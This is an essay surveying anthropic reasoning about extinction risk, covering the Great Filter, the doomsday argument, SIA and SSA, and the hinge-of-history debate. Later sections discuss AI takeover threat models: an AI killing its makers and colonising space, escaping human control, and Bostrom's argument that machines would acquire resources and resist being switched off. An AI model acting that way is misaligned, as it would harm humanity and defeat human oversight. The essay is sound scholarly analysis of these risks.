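The figures measure how well each rate would explain the record, not the probability that the rate is that high, which would also depend on a prior. An annual risk of one in 87,000 adds up to only about 0.6% over five centuries. Before applying the doomsday argument, Leslie estimated the risk over five centuries at 5%, so on this evidence most of that risk had to come from dangers that people create.

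Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether a selection effect could have misled them. People may have needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science before anyone could date a fossil. If so, anyone able to examine the record would find that humans had survived for a long time, even if early humans had been in great danger.

In their first model, the change that makes people capable of such research has the same small chance of happening every year. The resulting bias is small: even if the change would normally take billions of years, the limit in the one-in-a-million column rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the limit in the one-in-ten column by less than 2. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, those who develop science before dying out tend to do so quickly. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years, the few who developed science would have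 done so in roughly 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

The second and third models, in which the chance of the change grows over time or several steps have to happen in order, give similar results unless they make an early change almost impossible. In the fourth, the wait has a fixed length. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to appear, a record of 200,000 years would count as no evidence under the paper's method.

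They considered this last model implausible because human development seems to involve a good deal of chance. Some groups in Africa had artwork and advanced tools by about 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some people could be 100,000 years ahead of others, science could probably have arrived much earlier or later than it did.

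They also checked their limits against other species. The highest estimate they cite from mammal fossils is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or an annual risk of about one in 560,000 per species. That is well below the limit of one in 87,000 but slightly above the most optimistic limit, one in 870,000. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million years. The natural hazard that comes closest to the one-in-14,000 limit is a class of supervolcanic eruption that may happen every 17,000 years, and most of these are probably survivable. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba supereruption.

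None of this limits the risk from new technologies, or from natural diseases that modern travel can spread. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a rough comparison with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the highest limit they set on natural extinction risk. Both figures are guesses, but the natural limit is so low that even a small chance of extinction through war exceeds it. Ord drew on the same contrast between natural and human-made risks in *The Precipice* (2020).

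### Thomas's objection

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that the corrections in all three papers were unnecessary. He accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5. If the true rate is one eruption in two periods, survivors will tend to see eruptions in only one period in 11. But it doesn't follow that survivors who see one eruption in 11 periods should multiply their estimate by 5.5. They have also learned that they survived for 11 periods, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were that common.

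In the toy model, suppose that the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They have survived for 11 periods, which is about 280 times more likely at the lower rate. They then check the geological record and find exactly one eruption. Among survivors, this finding is about 3.9 times more likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasised. Together, survival and the geological record favour the lower rate by 280 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

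The result is the same for a coin. One head in 11 tosses is 72 times more likely if the chance of heads is one in 11 than if the coin is fair. How dangerous an eruption is doesn't affect the result, because the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions is the same at either eruption rate.

The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same property. There, α is the chance of a disaster in each of N periods, and β is the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that people survive and observe k disasters is

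C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to arrange k disasters among N periods. The part that depends on α is the ordinary formula for tossing a coin, and lethality enters only through the last factor. Starting with every value of α equally likely, someone who finds two disasters in four periods should estimate α at one half, exactly the observed frequency.

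Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had raised a similar objection with the example of an imagined planet where catastrophes can affect the colour of the sky. Among histories that end with a blue sky, the records of catastrophes would understate the danger on average. But someone who already has the record learns nothing more about the danger from the colour of the sky.

Thomas also explains why the shadow seems so convincing. People often introduce selection effects with a fishing net, as Sandberg does in the FHI explainer *Observer selection effects*, which mentions small fish escaping. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch of large fish is no evidence about how many small ones are in the pond. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of its holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have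 caught one. Similarly, people could not have found a lethal eruption in their past, but their existence is evidence about how often eruptions happen.

His main argument compares a human with a Martian who has studied the Earth from a planet that was never in danger. The Martian can obviously count humanity's long survival as evidence that the extinction rate is low. If the human knows all the same facts about both planets, it is hard to see why the human should reach a different conclusion. Only the Martian could have discovered that humanity was extinct, but neither of them did.

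Thomas's objection makes the conclusions of two of the papers more reassuring. He argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the eventual appearance of scientists as background, when it is part of the evidence. Including it would remove the correction in all four models, even the one with a fixed wait, and their original limits would stand. He similarly thinks that Tegmark and Bostrom could have used the 13.7 billion years that have passed without vacuum decay, which raises their 95% limit on τ from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion. He rejects the warning that geological records make potentially lethal catastrophes look rarer than they are.

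### One planet or many

Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in the post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and was over 80% confident of coming to agree with it entirely. In the comments, Trammell tested whether the result depended on a particular theory of anthropic reasoning. In Trammell's example, the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten, and a planet can last at most two years. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to about 36% under both the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA).

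Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added a second planet exposed to the same unknown risk. SIA still gives 36%, but SSA now gives 38.5%. Trammell traced the difference to the doomsday argument. SSA favours worlds with fewer observers, and people on one planet can still be unsure how many live on the other.

The gap can be larger if the danger comes before any observers have evolved. Suppose that a vast number of planets face the same risk, and that either half of them or 90% of them survive it, with both possibilities equally likely at first. In both cases, every observer lives on a planet that survived. Under SSA, someone who counts all observers in their reference class therefore learns nothing about the risk from their own planet's survival, and still gives a 50% probability to only half the planets surviving. Under SIA, that probability falls to 36% because the safer universe contains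 more observers.

Brewer and colleagues were not replying to Thomas, but their method gives the same result as SSA here, because extra surviving planets make Alice more likely to exist but less likely to be selected. They are similarly cautious about the origin of life, which they think could be rare even though it appeared early on Earth.

Thomas would not accept SSA's starting point. He thinks people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, and should not worry much about what they would have believed without knowing who or where they were. On his view, if the Earth's known chance of survival is 50% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower, its survival favours the lower rate in the usual way.

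The disagreement matters mostly for risks that are the same everywhere. Volcanic activity presumably varies from planet to planet, so survivors will tend to live on the quieter ones, and a long record is good evidence that their planet is quiet. Finnveden pointed out that SSA and SIA agree about this. The rate of vacuum decay would probably depend on laws of physics that apply to every planet, so in a large enough universe, anyone who accepts SSA still has a reason to use Tegmark and Bostrom's method. They would get 2.5 billion years, while Thomas gets 4.5 billion, but the difference has no practical effect on the risk this century.

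Someone can accept the anthropic shadow without accepting the doomsday argument. The shadow is a problem with estimating a hazard from incomplete records. If astronomers somehow knew that the chance of an asteroid ending humanity this century was exactly 5%, they would not need the crater record, and any bias in it would not matter. Thomas would leave the chance at 5%, but someone who applied SSA to all humans, past and future, would still raise it, much as the serpent revised Eve's known chance of conceiving.

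## The Great Filter and AI in rationalist debate

While FHI's researchers looked for signs of danger in the Earth's history, the economist Robin Hanson looked at the rest of the universe, where nobody has found any sign of life. He began arguing about this on the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. The discussion later moved to his blog, Overcoming Bias, and to LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Both sites were central to the rationalist movement, whose members want to reason better and often worry about AI. Hanson rejected the doomsday argument, but his own argument also gives reason to fear for humanity's future.

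### Nine steps from dead matter

Bostrom was recommending Hanson's essay on the Great Filter by 1996. In the September 1998 version, *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson argued that life tends to spread wherever it can. He gave humanity a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to colonise the galaxy, at close to the speed of light, within a million years. If even one civilisation did this, the results would be visible. Its solar collectors would change the appearance of stars, and it might take whole planets apart for materials. Yet astronomers can explain what they see by lifeless physical processes. None of the roughly billion trillion stars seems to have produced such a civilisation.

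Hanson listed nine steps on the path to a spacefaring civilisation: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and colonisation. At least one step must be far harder than it looks. Humanity may have a bright future if the hard steps are all in the past, but if the early steps were easy, something ahead must stop almost every civilisation that reaches our stage.

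Hanson showed that life's appearance soon after the Earth cooled does not reliably show that the early steps were easy. Suppose that you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and that on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost certainly fail, but in the rare cases where you succeed, the third lock takes an average of 0.2 hours and the last two take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, people could only have evolved on a planet where every step happened in time, so the time a hard step took does not show how hard it was.

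Hanson guessed from the fossil record that there had been seven to nine hard biological steps. He added two more, finding the right sort of planet and avoiding self-destruction. If each of eleven steps had a one in 100 chance, only one star in 10²² would get through, which is enough to explain why we see no other civilizations. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in early biology, but even a small part still ahead would be alarming. In *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010), he calculated that if a tenth of the filter lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1% chance of getting through. He measured this tenth logarithmically. A filter that lets through only one in 10²⁰ consists of twenty factors of ten, so a tenth of it is two factors of ten, or one in 100.

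Hanson referred readers to Leslie's book for a list of possible future disasters, but wrote that his concern had "a different basis" from the arguments of Leslie and Gott, which he thought depended much more on other assumptions. His argument uses the number of planets that seem to have produced no advanced civilization, rather than the number of people already born, as theirs do.

### Hanson's critique of the doomsday argument

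Hanson had spent part of the previous month on the doomsday argument. On 14 August 1998 he told the Extropian list, in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, that he had been reconsidering it for 24 hours, with the help of Leslie's book and Bostrom's paper. He published *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (Hanson, 1998) on 27 August. Three days later, in *Doomsday Closing Argument* (Hanson, 1998), he ended a long exchange with Bostrom on the list.

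Hanson's main complaint was that doomsayers start from the wrong prior. Suppose the population grows exponentially until humanity suddenly dies out at a population of 10ᵈ, with every value of d from 0 to 20 equally likely in advance. The population is now about 10¹⁰, which rules out values of d below 10 and leaves the rest equally likely. The median forecast is then that the population will grow another 100,000-fold before extinction. Most people in such a history live near the end, but anyone born while the population is far below 10²⁰ knows that they may be early.

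Doomsayers answer with the amnesia case, in which you forget your place in history and then learn that it is early. Hanson replied that having amnesia is itself informative. Someone might wake up hungover in a hotel room, remembering only that they are a musician on tour. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as many days in hotels as the others, so they account for half of all musicians' hotel days. The musician should therefore put their chance of a lasting career at 50%, not 25%. Similarly, someone who knows only that they are alive somewhere in human history should expect a long history, because long histories contain more people. Learning that they live early cancels this increase and returns them to their original estimate, as it does under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

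Hanson also built a toy world with four places and five moments in time. In one possible universe, humans never evolve. Each of the other three has a human at the same place at time 3. One has no other humans, another has three humans in all, and the last has three humans and four posthumans. If all four universes were equally likely and you learn that you are the human at time 3, you can rule out only the first, so the chance that humans die out at once is one third.

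A doomsayer instead divides each universe's probability equally among its members, which gives the three remaining universes weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/7. The chance of immediate extinction is then about 68%, based on Hanson's fractions, though he printed 72%. The chance falls to 60% if the reference class includes only humans, and to 32% if it includes humans, posthumans and monkeys.

Hanson thought this procedure made little sense unless "souls wait for God to choose their bodies". He proposed that if people must imagine having been somebody else, they should also imagine having been a rock. If every place and time in all four universes is treated as equally likely, whatever occupies it, the answer returns to one third. Bostrom would reply that self-sampling requires no souls. Hanson's alternative also has the main defect of SIA. He admitted that if there is any chance of a universe with infinitely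 many humans, his method makes it certain that people live in one. If he could not fix this, he preferred to return to ordinary probabilities and ignore the question of who one might have been.

In August 2007, the blog Marginal Revolution posted an excerpt from Hanson's critique as *Robin Hanson crushes the Doomsday Argument* (2007). *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that people get strange results when they deliberately ignore things they know, such as when they live. A defender of the doomsday argument could accept that all evidence counts and still ask how probable that evidence was under each hypothesis. Hanson's toy world is more useful here because it shows which prior produces the doomsday result.

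### Hoping for a dead Mars

In 2008 Bostrom brought Hanson's argument to a wider audience with an essay in MIT Technology Review, "Where Are They?" In a passage that Wei Dai (2010) quotes in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Bostrom wrote, "It would be good news if we find Mars to be completely sterile." He thought finding bacteria there would be bad news, and finding the fossil of a small mammal would be very bad news.

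Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the filter comes before simple life, 30% that it comes between simple life and humans, and 10% that it lies ahead. If life began independently on both Earth and Mars, the step to simple life cannot be very hard. Ruling out a filter there raises the chance that it comes between simple life and humans to 75%, and the chance that it lies ahead to 25%. A fossil mammal on Mars would also rule out many of the steps between simple life and humans, making a filter ahead more likely still.

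Bostrom's argument requires that life on Mars arose independently of life on Earth. Hanson had already pointed out that people would learn little from Martian bacteria if rocks had carried life between the two planets. Bostrom's conclusion follows from ordinary reasoning about where the hard steps could be, and doesn't depend on SIA or on anyone's birth rank.

Sandberg argues in the blog post *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that an empty sky is not such bad news by itself. Estimates of how often life and intelligence emerge differ by at least 100 orders of magnitude, while estimates of how long civilisations last differ by only about seven. Learning that the galaxy is not full of aliens should change the most uncertain estimates the most. People should therefore conclude mainly that life or intelligence is rare, and the stars "are not foretelling our doom". Sandberg adds that a filter in the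 past would not make humanity safe. The conclusion could also change if scientists became much more certain about the early steps, which is why discovering life on Mars would matter.

### How SIA brings doom back

Many people had adopted SIA because it cancels the original doomsday shift. Two years after Bostrom's essay, Katja Grace combined SIA with the Great Filter and argued, in *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010), that SIA makes a late filter much more likely.

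Her diagram shows three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. One planet always reaches the last stage, but the filter can stop the other two before the first, second or third stage. The three possibilities have total populations of 3, 5 and 7, so SIA at first favours them in those proportions. At the middle stage, however, the populations are 1, 1 and 3. Once people take account of the stage they are at, these become the odds, and the chance of a late filter has risen from a third to 60%.

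Grace noted that the shift would be much larger with a realistic number of planets. Suppose there are a million. If the filter is early, one produces a civilisation at humanity's stage, and that civilisation goes on to colonise space. If the filter is late, 1,000 produce such civilisations, but only one gets further. Someone looking at the sky would see much the same thing in both cases.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
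|---|---|---|
| Planets | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations that reach humanity's stage | 1 | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that get further | 1 | 1 |
| Probability before SIA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after SIA | 0.1% | 99.9% |

SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of civilisations it puts in humanity's position, which turns even odds into odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a late filter. Humanity is certain to get further if the filter is early and has a one in 1,000 chance if it is late, so this weighting lowers its overall chance from about 50% to about 0.2%.

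Even a strong prior for an early filter might not prevent this. In a passage that Xu quotes in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Grace argues that someone who gives only a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead would still end up fairly confident of a large future filter. If the whole filter is twenty factors of ten, half of it is a factor of ten billion, which outweighs the one in a billion prior. Xu notes, however, that SIA cannot raise the number of civilisations so high that humans would expect to have seen some nearby.

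Birth rank plays no part in this calculation. "Doom" also has a different meaning, since a civilisation that stays at home for a billion years fails to get through the filter, just like one that dies out. By Bostrom's definition, staying at home could be an existential disaster only if it meant a drastic and permanent loss of potential.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, tried to find out how much of the danger might be harmless. They assumed that some civilisations spread between galaxies, leaving less empty space for others to appear in. Let q be the probability that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to do this. Under SIA, and with great uncertainty about how often civilisations appear, the prior probability of each value of q should be divided by q:

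P(q) → P(q) ÷ q.

If q is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, for example, the division makes 10% nine times as likely as 90%, and the average chance falls from 50% to 18%. Olson and Ord then broke q into separate hurdles, such as surviving until the technology exists and choosing to use it, and the same rule applies to each. People who accept the calculation must therefore raise their estimate of every independent danger that all civilisations face, and cannot attribute the whole effect to civilisations that prefer to stay at home.

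The model also gives a way to test SIA. Fast colonisers fill the universe sooner and leave less room for civilisations like humanity. If the greatest practical speed of expansion is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light, SIA makes the slower one about 99.9% likely. Olson and Ord therefore expected Breakthrough Starshot, a project to build a probe that travels at 20% of the speed of light, to meet frustrating difficulties. Evidence that high speeds are practical would discredit both the prediction about speed and the one about human survival. Searching the sky and finding nobody would also weaken the prediction about speed but leave the estimate of q unchanged. Only starting to colonise space would bring that estimate back up.

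Grace went on to write an honours thesis about these problems, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010). It compared SIA with the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and with Radford Neal's method, which considers only the probability that someone with exactly your experiences exists. At most one of the three can be right. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of the thesis, she argued that people need not settle which is right, because all three basically make larger future filters more likely.

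But under SSA the result depends on the reference class. If the class includes people who live after the filter, SSA favours a large future filter for the same reason as in the original doomsday argument. If it includes only people at humanity's present stage, everyone in it would be at that stage wherever the filter is, so the odds in the million-planet example remain even. Bostrom rejects SIA and allows narrow reference classes, so he can worry about fossils on Mars without accepting Grace's odds of 1,000 to 1.

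### Simulations and filters without exceptions

In a post that draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu accepts SIA for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to Grace's conclusion. Civilisations that get through the filter could run simulations of people in humanity's position. Suppose a colonised galaxy would contain a trillion of these simulated people for every living person in a galaxy of doomed civilisations. SIA then favours the colonised galaxy by a trillion to one. Even someone who initially saw only a one in a million chance that such simulations were possible would end up favouring the colonised galaxy by a million to one.

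On this reasoning, SIA implies that people are probably living in a simulation, and gives little information about how often unsimulated civilisations die out. The modelling discussed in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* gives a similar result, in that SIA no longer implies doom when simulated people are included.

This is a good reply to anyone who accepts SIA, since a person who lets the number of observers outweigh all other evidence about the filter has no obvious reason not to apply the same reasoning elsewhere. It is less clearly reassuring, because Bostrom ranked the shutdown of a simulation third among his bangs. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has another reason to reject SIA, and without SIA Grace's argument fails too. Xu and Shulman did not endorse SIA themselves.

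It is also hard to find something that could be the filter. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, pointed out that a Great Filter can have almost no exceptions. If 1,000 civilisations reached humanity's stage and nuclear war destroyed 90% of them, 100 would be left to colonise the galaxy. He therefore thought nuclear war and global warming were unlikely to be a late filter, though this doesn't make them any less dangerous to humanity. Shulman argued that if nearly every civilisation fails, most of those that noticed the problem must have failed too, so noticing it and taking the obvious precautions cannot be enough.

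### Why AI is a poor candidate

An AI that destroyed its makers would not explain an empty sky if it then collected materials and energy from other star systems, because it would be as visible as any other coloniser. This counts against AI as the Great Filter, even though it might seem to fit Alexander's requirement, since any civilisation that keeps improving its computers could eventually build a machine it cannot control. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post by the pseudonymous LessWrong user Thrasymachus, drew this conclusion about "unfriendly AI" (UFAI).

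Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, made a related point in a deliberately brief LessWrong post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). He argued that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilisation builds one. If AI is easy to build, humanity may be about to build it, so the filter must be in the past.

Commenters found several gaps. An AI might have no reason to leave its planet, or travel between stars might be impossible for machines too. One asked about a negative utilitarian AI that destroyed all life on its planet to prevent suffering. Another thought civilisations might usually die just before they could build AI, and got the reply that different civilisations would probably develop technologies in different orders. AI could be the Great Filter only if it nearly always killed its makers and then stayed on its planet. This is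 possible, but it is much more specific than the prediction that AI is dangerous.

Grace took the point further in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If AI were about to spread from Earth and take over the reachable universe, humanity would have passed the whole filter, and few other civilisations could ever have been in its position. SIA favours possibilities with many such civilisations, so it counts heavily against this kind of AI takeover. Grace wrote that people would be less likely to "horribly colonize" space, and also less likely to colonise it peacefully.

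This would be a strange reason to stop worrying about AI. The factor could be so large that hardly any evidence from computer science would matter, much as the presumptuous philosopher thinks the physicists don't need to run their experiment. If there were strong evidence that AI could soon escape human control and spread into space, it would be more reasonable to doubt SIA than to dismiss the evidence. Xu's reply also applies, because a universe full of AI might contain a great many simulated humans.

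*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion without SIA. It argues that unless humanity is unique, something must stop civilisations before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude. That might be self-destruction, but it cannot be an AI that consumes resources without limit. The argument depends on the assumption that humanity is not unique. Hanson and Sandberg both thought that the hardest steps were probably in the past, in which case humanity could easily be the first civilisation in its part of the universe to get this far.

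### Anthropic decision theory

Wei Dai doubted that people should hope for an early filter. In one of his examples, an almost perfect predictor hid a device in the solar system a million years ago and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, nothing happens. If it landed heads and the predictor expected you to press a certain button, the device destroys the Earth just after you press it. If it landed heads and the predictor expected you not to press it, the device destroyed the Earth at once. He argued that you should press the button, because that gives life on Earth an extra million years if the coin landed heads. He concluded that a late filter is better than an early one, and asked why anyone would call it bad news.

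One commenter answered that choosing is different from finding out. A coin toss tomorrow is better than the same toss today, but a toss that has already come up tails is better than either. Another said that people who already know they exist will naturally be discouraged to learn that the worst lies ahead. Wei Dai conceded that he might be wrong, because he did not really know the purpose of calling something "bad news". His practical advice is easier to defend, which was that people should act as if they were deciding for everyone in their position, in every universe that might exist.

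Starting in 2011, Armstrong developed this approach into anthropic decision theory. Under this theory, you make the choice that would best serve your values if everyone in your position made the same one. You do this without estimating how likely you are to be in one world or another.

In the Incubator, a coin toss creates one person on tails or 100 on heads. Before anyone opens their door, each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads. If they all want to maximise the total gain, the ticket is worth buying for up to 99 cents, because 100 people win on heads and only one loses on tails. If they want to maximise the average gain, the number of winners doesn't matter and the limit is 50 cents.

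Now suppose only the person in cell 1 can buy a ticket, after reading the number on the door. There is one buyer whichever way the coin landed. Someone who cares about the total will pay up to 50 cents, but someone who cares about the average will pay only about 1 cent, because money won on heads changes the average a hundredth as much as money lost on tails.

| Aim | Highest price before opening the door | Highest price after reading 1 |
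|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 99 cents | 50 cents |
| Largest average gain | 50 cents | 1 cent |

The first row matches SIA's probabilities of heads, and the second matches SSA's. The people in the two rows can agree about everything in the world, including the coin, and still bet differently because they value different things.

The same is true of the doomsday argument. In the earlier example, there is a 5% chance that there will be 200 billion humans in all and a 95% chance that there will be 200 trillion. A person who wants to raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives should bet as if the smaller number had a 98% chance, because a dollar won today changes the average 1,000 times as much if there are 1,000 times fewer people. A person who wants to raise total welfare should bet as if it had a 5% chance.

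The 98% is no longer a forecast, though, and it doesn't make preventing extinction more urgent. If future people will be about as well off as people so far, their existence won't change the average, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to ensure that they exist. That person bets as if extinction were likely but has less reason than most people to try to prevent it.

People who care about total welfare can avoid the conclusion of the doomsday argument, but not that of Grace's argument. If 1,000 civilisations make the same decision as humanity when the filter is late, and only one does when it is early, a precaution that helps each of them equally does 1,000 times as much good if the filter is late. Wei Dai accepted this as a reason for spending more on preventing late filters, even though the spending would be wasted if the filter was early. Shulman, commenting on *Quantifying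 anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, treated SIA and anthropic decision theory with a total view as giving roughly the same estimates. In a post, Xu preferred an approach like Armstrong's to SIA because it is better at avoiding self-destructive confusions. But people using anthropic decision theory still have to judge humanity's chances of survival from the evidence they already had.

### If AIs count as observers

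Leslie and Bostrom disagreed about whether thinking machines belong in the reference class. Grace showed how much predictions about AI depend on the answer. If the class includes AIs, the self-sampling assumption makes it very unlikely that AI will spread through the universe, because humans would then be extraordinarily early among observers. If the class excludes them, the doomsday argument makes it much more likely that something, perhaps AI, will soon wipe out humans.

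Suppose there are three equally likely futures. In the first, humanity dies out after 200 billion people and leaves no successors. In the second, it also ends at 200 billion, but 200 quadrillion AI minds replace it. In the third, there are eventually 200 trillion humans and no AI minds.

| Future | Prior | Only humans count | Humans and AIs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 33.3% | 49.98% | 99.9% |
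| Replacement by AI | 33.3% | 49.98% | 0.0001% |
| A long human future | 33.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the doomsday argument counts only humans, it predicts that few more biological humans will be born. It doesn't favour AI over a plague as the cause, since the total number of humans would be the same either way. If the argument counts AIs too, it predicts few future minds of any kind. This makes replacement by AI almost impossible, along with any other future containing many minds, and leaves only an early end with no successors.

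The second column of results also depends on how people count minds. If each mind counts as one observer, a single enormous AI that replaced humanity would add only one, and replacement would be about as likely as extinction without successors. But if people count observer-moments, as Bostrom proposed, one AI that thought for billions of years could have more of them than everybody who has ever lived. If the AI were not conscious, as Leslie feared, it might not count at all. Birth rank doesn't help settle these questions, and the doomsday argument can't predict anything about machines until they are settled.

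Hanson had warned of a related bias in 1998. People who want to feel educated tend to define "educated" as having at least as much schooling as they do. Humans may likewise be tempted to define the reference class as creatures at least as clever as humans. That definition excludes the monkeys that lowered the chance of doom in his toy world, but includes future superintelligent machines.

### What the case for AI risk rests on

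The best-known arguments that AI could destroy humanity are about how machines would behave, and don't depend on the Great Filter or on how many humans have been born. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first machine to become much more capable than humans might gain enough of a lead to shape the future as it liked. Such a machine need not care about people, he argued, because great intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Machines with very different goals would also have similar reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching them off.

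The book discusses observation selection effects in connection with how hard it is to build AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers could do it too. But observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. Bostrom and Shulman had asked in 2012 how far people can therefore trust the Earth's history as evidence about AI, a question with no direct bearing on how soon humanity will end.

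Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers do not design the goals of modern AI systems in detail. They train the systems to perform well, and the resulting drives may differ from what anyone intended. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said, "You don't get what you train for," and compared training with evolution. A taste for rich food helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but their descendants invented foods that satisfy the same taste and make them ill. The comparison is open to dispute as an account of training, since developers can watch and correct their systems in ways that evolution could not.

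## Effective altruists on whether this century is unusually important

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about superintelligence imply that people alive in the next few decades could determine the future for everyone born after them. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, thought this was a reason to doubt the arguments. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them had made existential risk their priority. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) noticed that they often combined longtermism, the view that the value of an action depends mainly on its effects in the very distant future, with the belief that people will never have a better chance to influence that future than they have now. The second belief is called the hinge of history hypothesis,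 after a phrase of the philosopher Derek Parfit.

The hypothesis affects what longtermists should do with their money. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 invested today would be worth about $17,000 in 200 years, so anyone who expects better opportunities later has a reason to save. MacAskill therefore measures the influence of a time by the expected good someone could do by spending a fixed amount then. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of human history, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as influential.

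### The case for a low prior

MacAskill began with a rough estimate of the chance that this century is the most influential. The last stars will form in about a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of centuries still to come is at least a million. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a one in a million chance. Later centuries have less future left to influence, so he also considered only the first tenth of them, which gives one in 100,000.

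He later restated the prior more carefully. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the probability that this is the most influential one is 1/n. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) counted people instead of centuries. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the probability that you are among the million most influential people ever is one in 100 million.

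Evidence can overcome a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet people believe the order they see when someone deals the cards. But if the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is suspicious in the same way, because an obvious alternative explanation is that people have overestimated the importance of their own time. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

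Raising the probability that this century is unusually influential from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a factor of about three, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive evidence. When MacAskill was writing, the case for an unusually influential century consisted mostly of informal arguments about future technology, and he did not see how such arguments could be that strong.

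He found the argument from economic growth stronger. The world economy was growing by about 3.5% a year, and even 2% growth cannot last another 10,000 years, since by then there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Cold Takes' *Most important century* uses the same fact to argue that this century may be the most important, adding that if growth accelerates again, perhaps because of AI, the economy could reach its limits within this century. MacAskill agreed that rapid growth makes the present unusual, but thought that the most influential time could just as easily come in the next few thousand years. In the 2019 post he put the probability of the hinge of history hypothesis at between 0.1% and 1%, and said the numbers felt "very made-up".

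MacAskill's other main argument, which doesn't use self-sampling, is that people today should expect their successors to know better how to spend money to help the distant future. Someone in 1600 with that aim would have done better to leave money to people today, who know far more about science and, MacAskill thinks, about ethics. This is a good argument for saving if humanity survives to spend the money.

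### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, who had worked on the limit on natural extinction at FHI, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the argument depended mostly on its prior, and that the prior was wrong. Some decisive events, such as human extinction or one set of values taking permanent control, can happen only once. If one happens in an early century, it cannot happen in a later one, so the prior should be higher for early centuries than for late ones.

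Ord illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If every possible rate is equally likely at first, and the event has failed to happen in n periods, then

P(it happens in the next period) = 1/(n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century comes to about one in 2,000. Ord preferred a slightly different starting assumption, which halves the chance to one in 4,000. But he also thought people should measure history in lifetimes. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of history. The two starting assumptions then give chances of about one in 20 and one in 40.

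MacAskill had suggested that the evidence for the hinge of history might have a Bayes factor of at most 100. With his prior of one in 100,000, a factor of 100 raises the odds from 1:99,999 to 100:99,999, so the probability is still only 0.1%. With Ord's prior of one in 20, it raises the odds from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of 84%.

| Prior | Before the evidence | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | After a factor of 100 |
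|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 | 0.01% |
| Equal chances for the first 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 222 | 4.8% |
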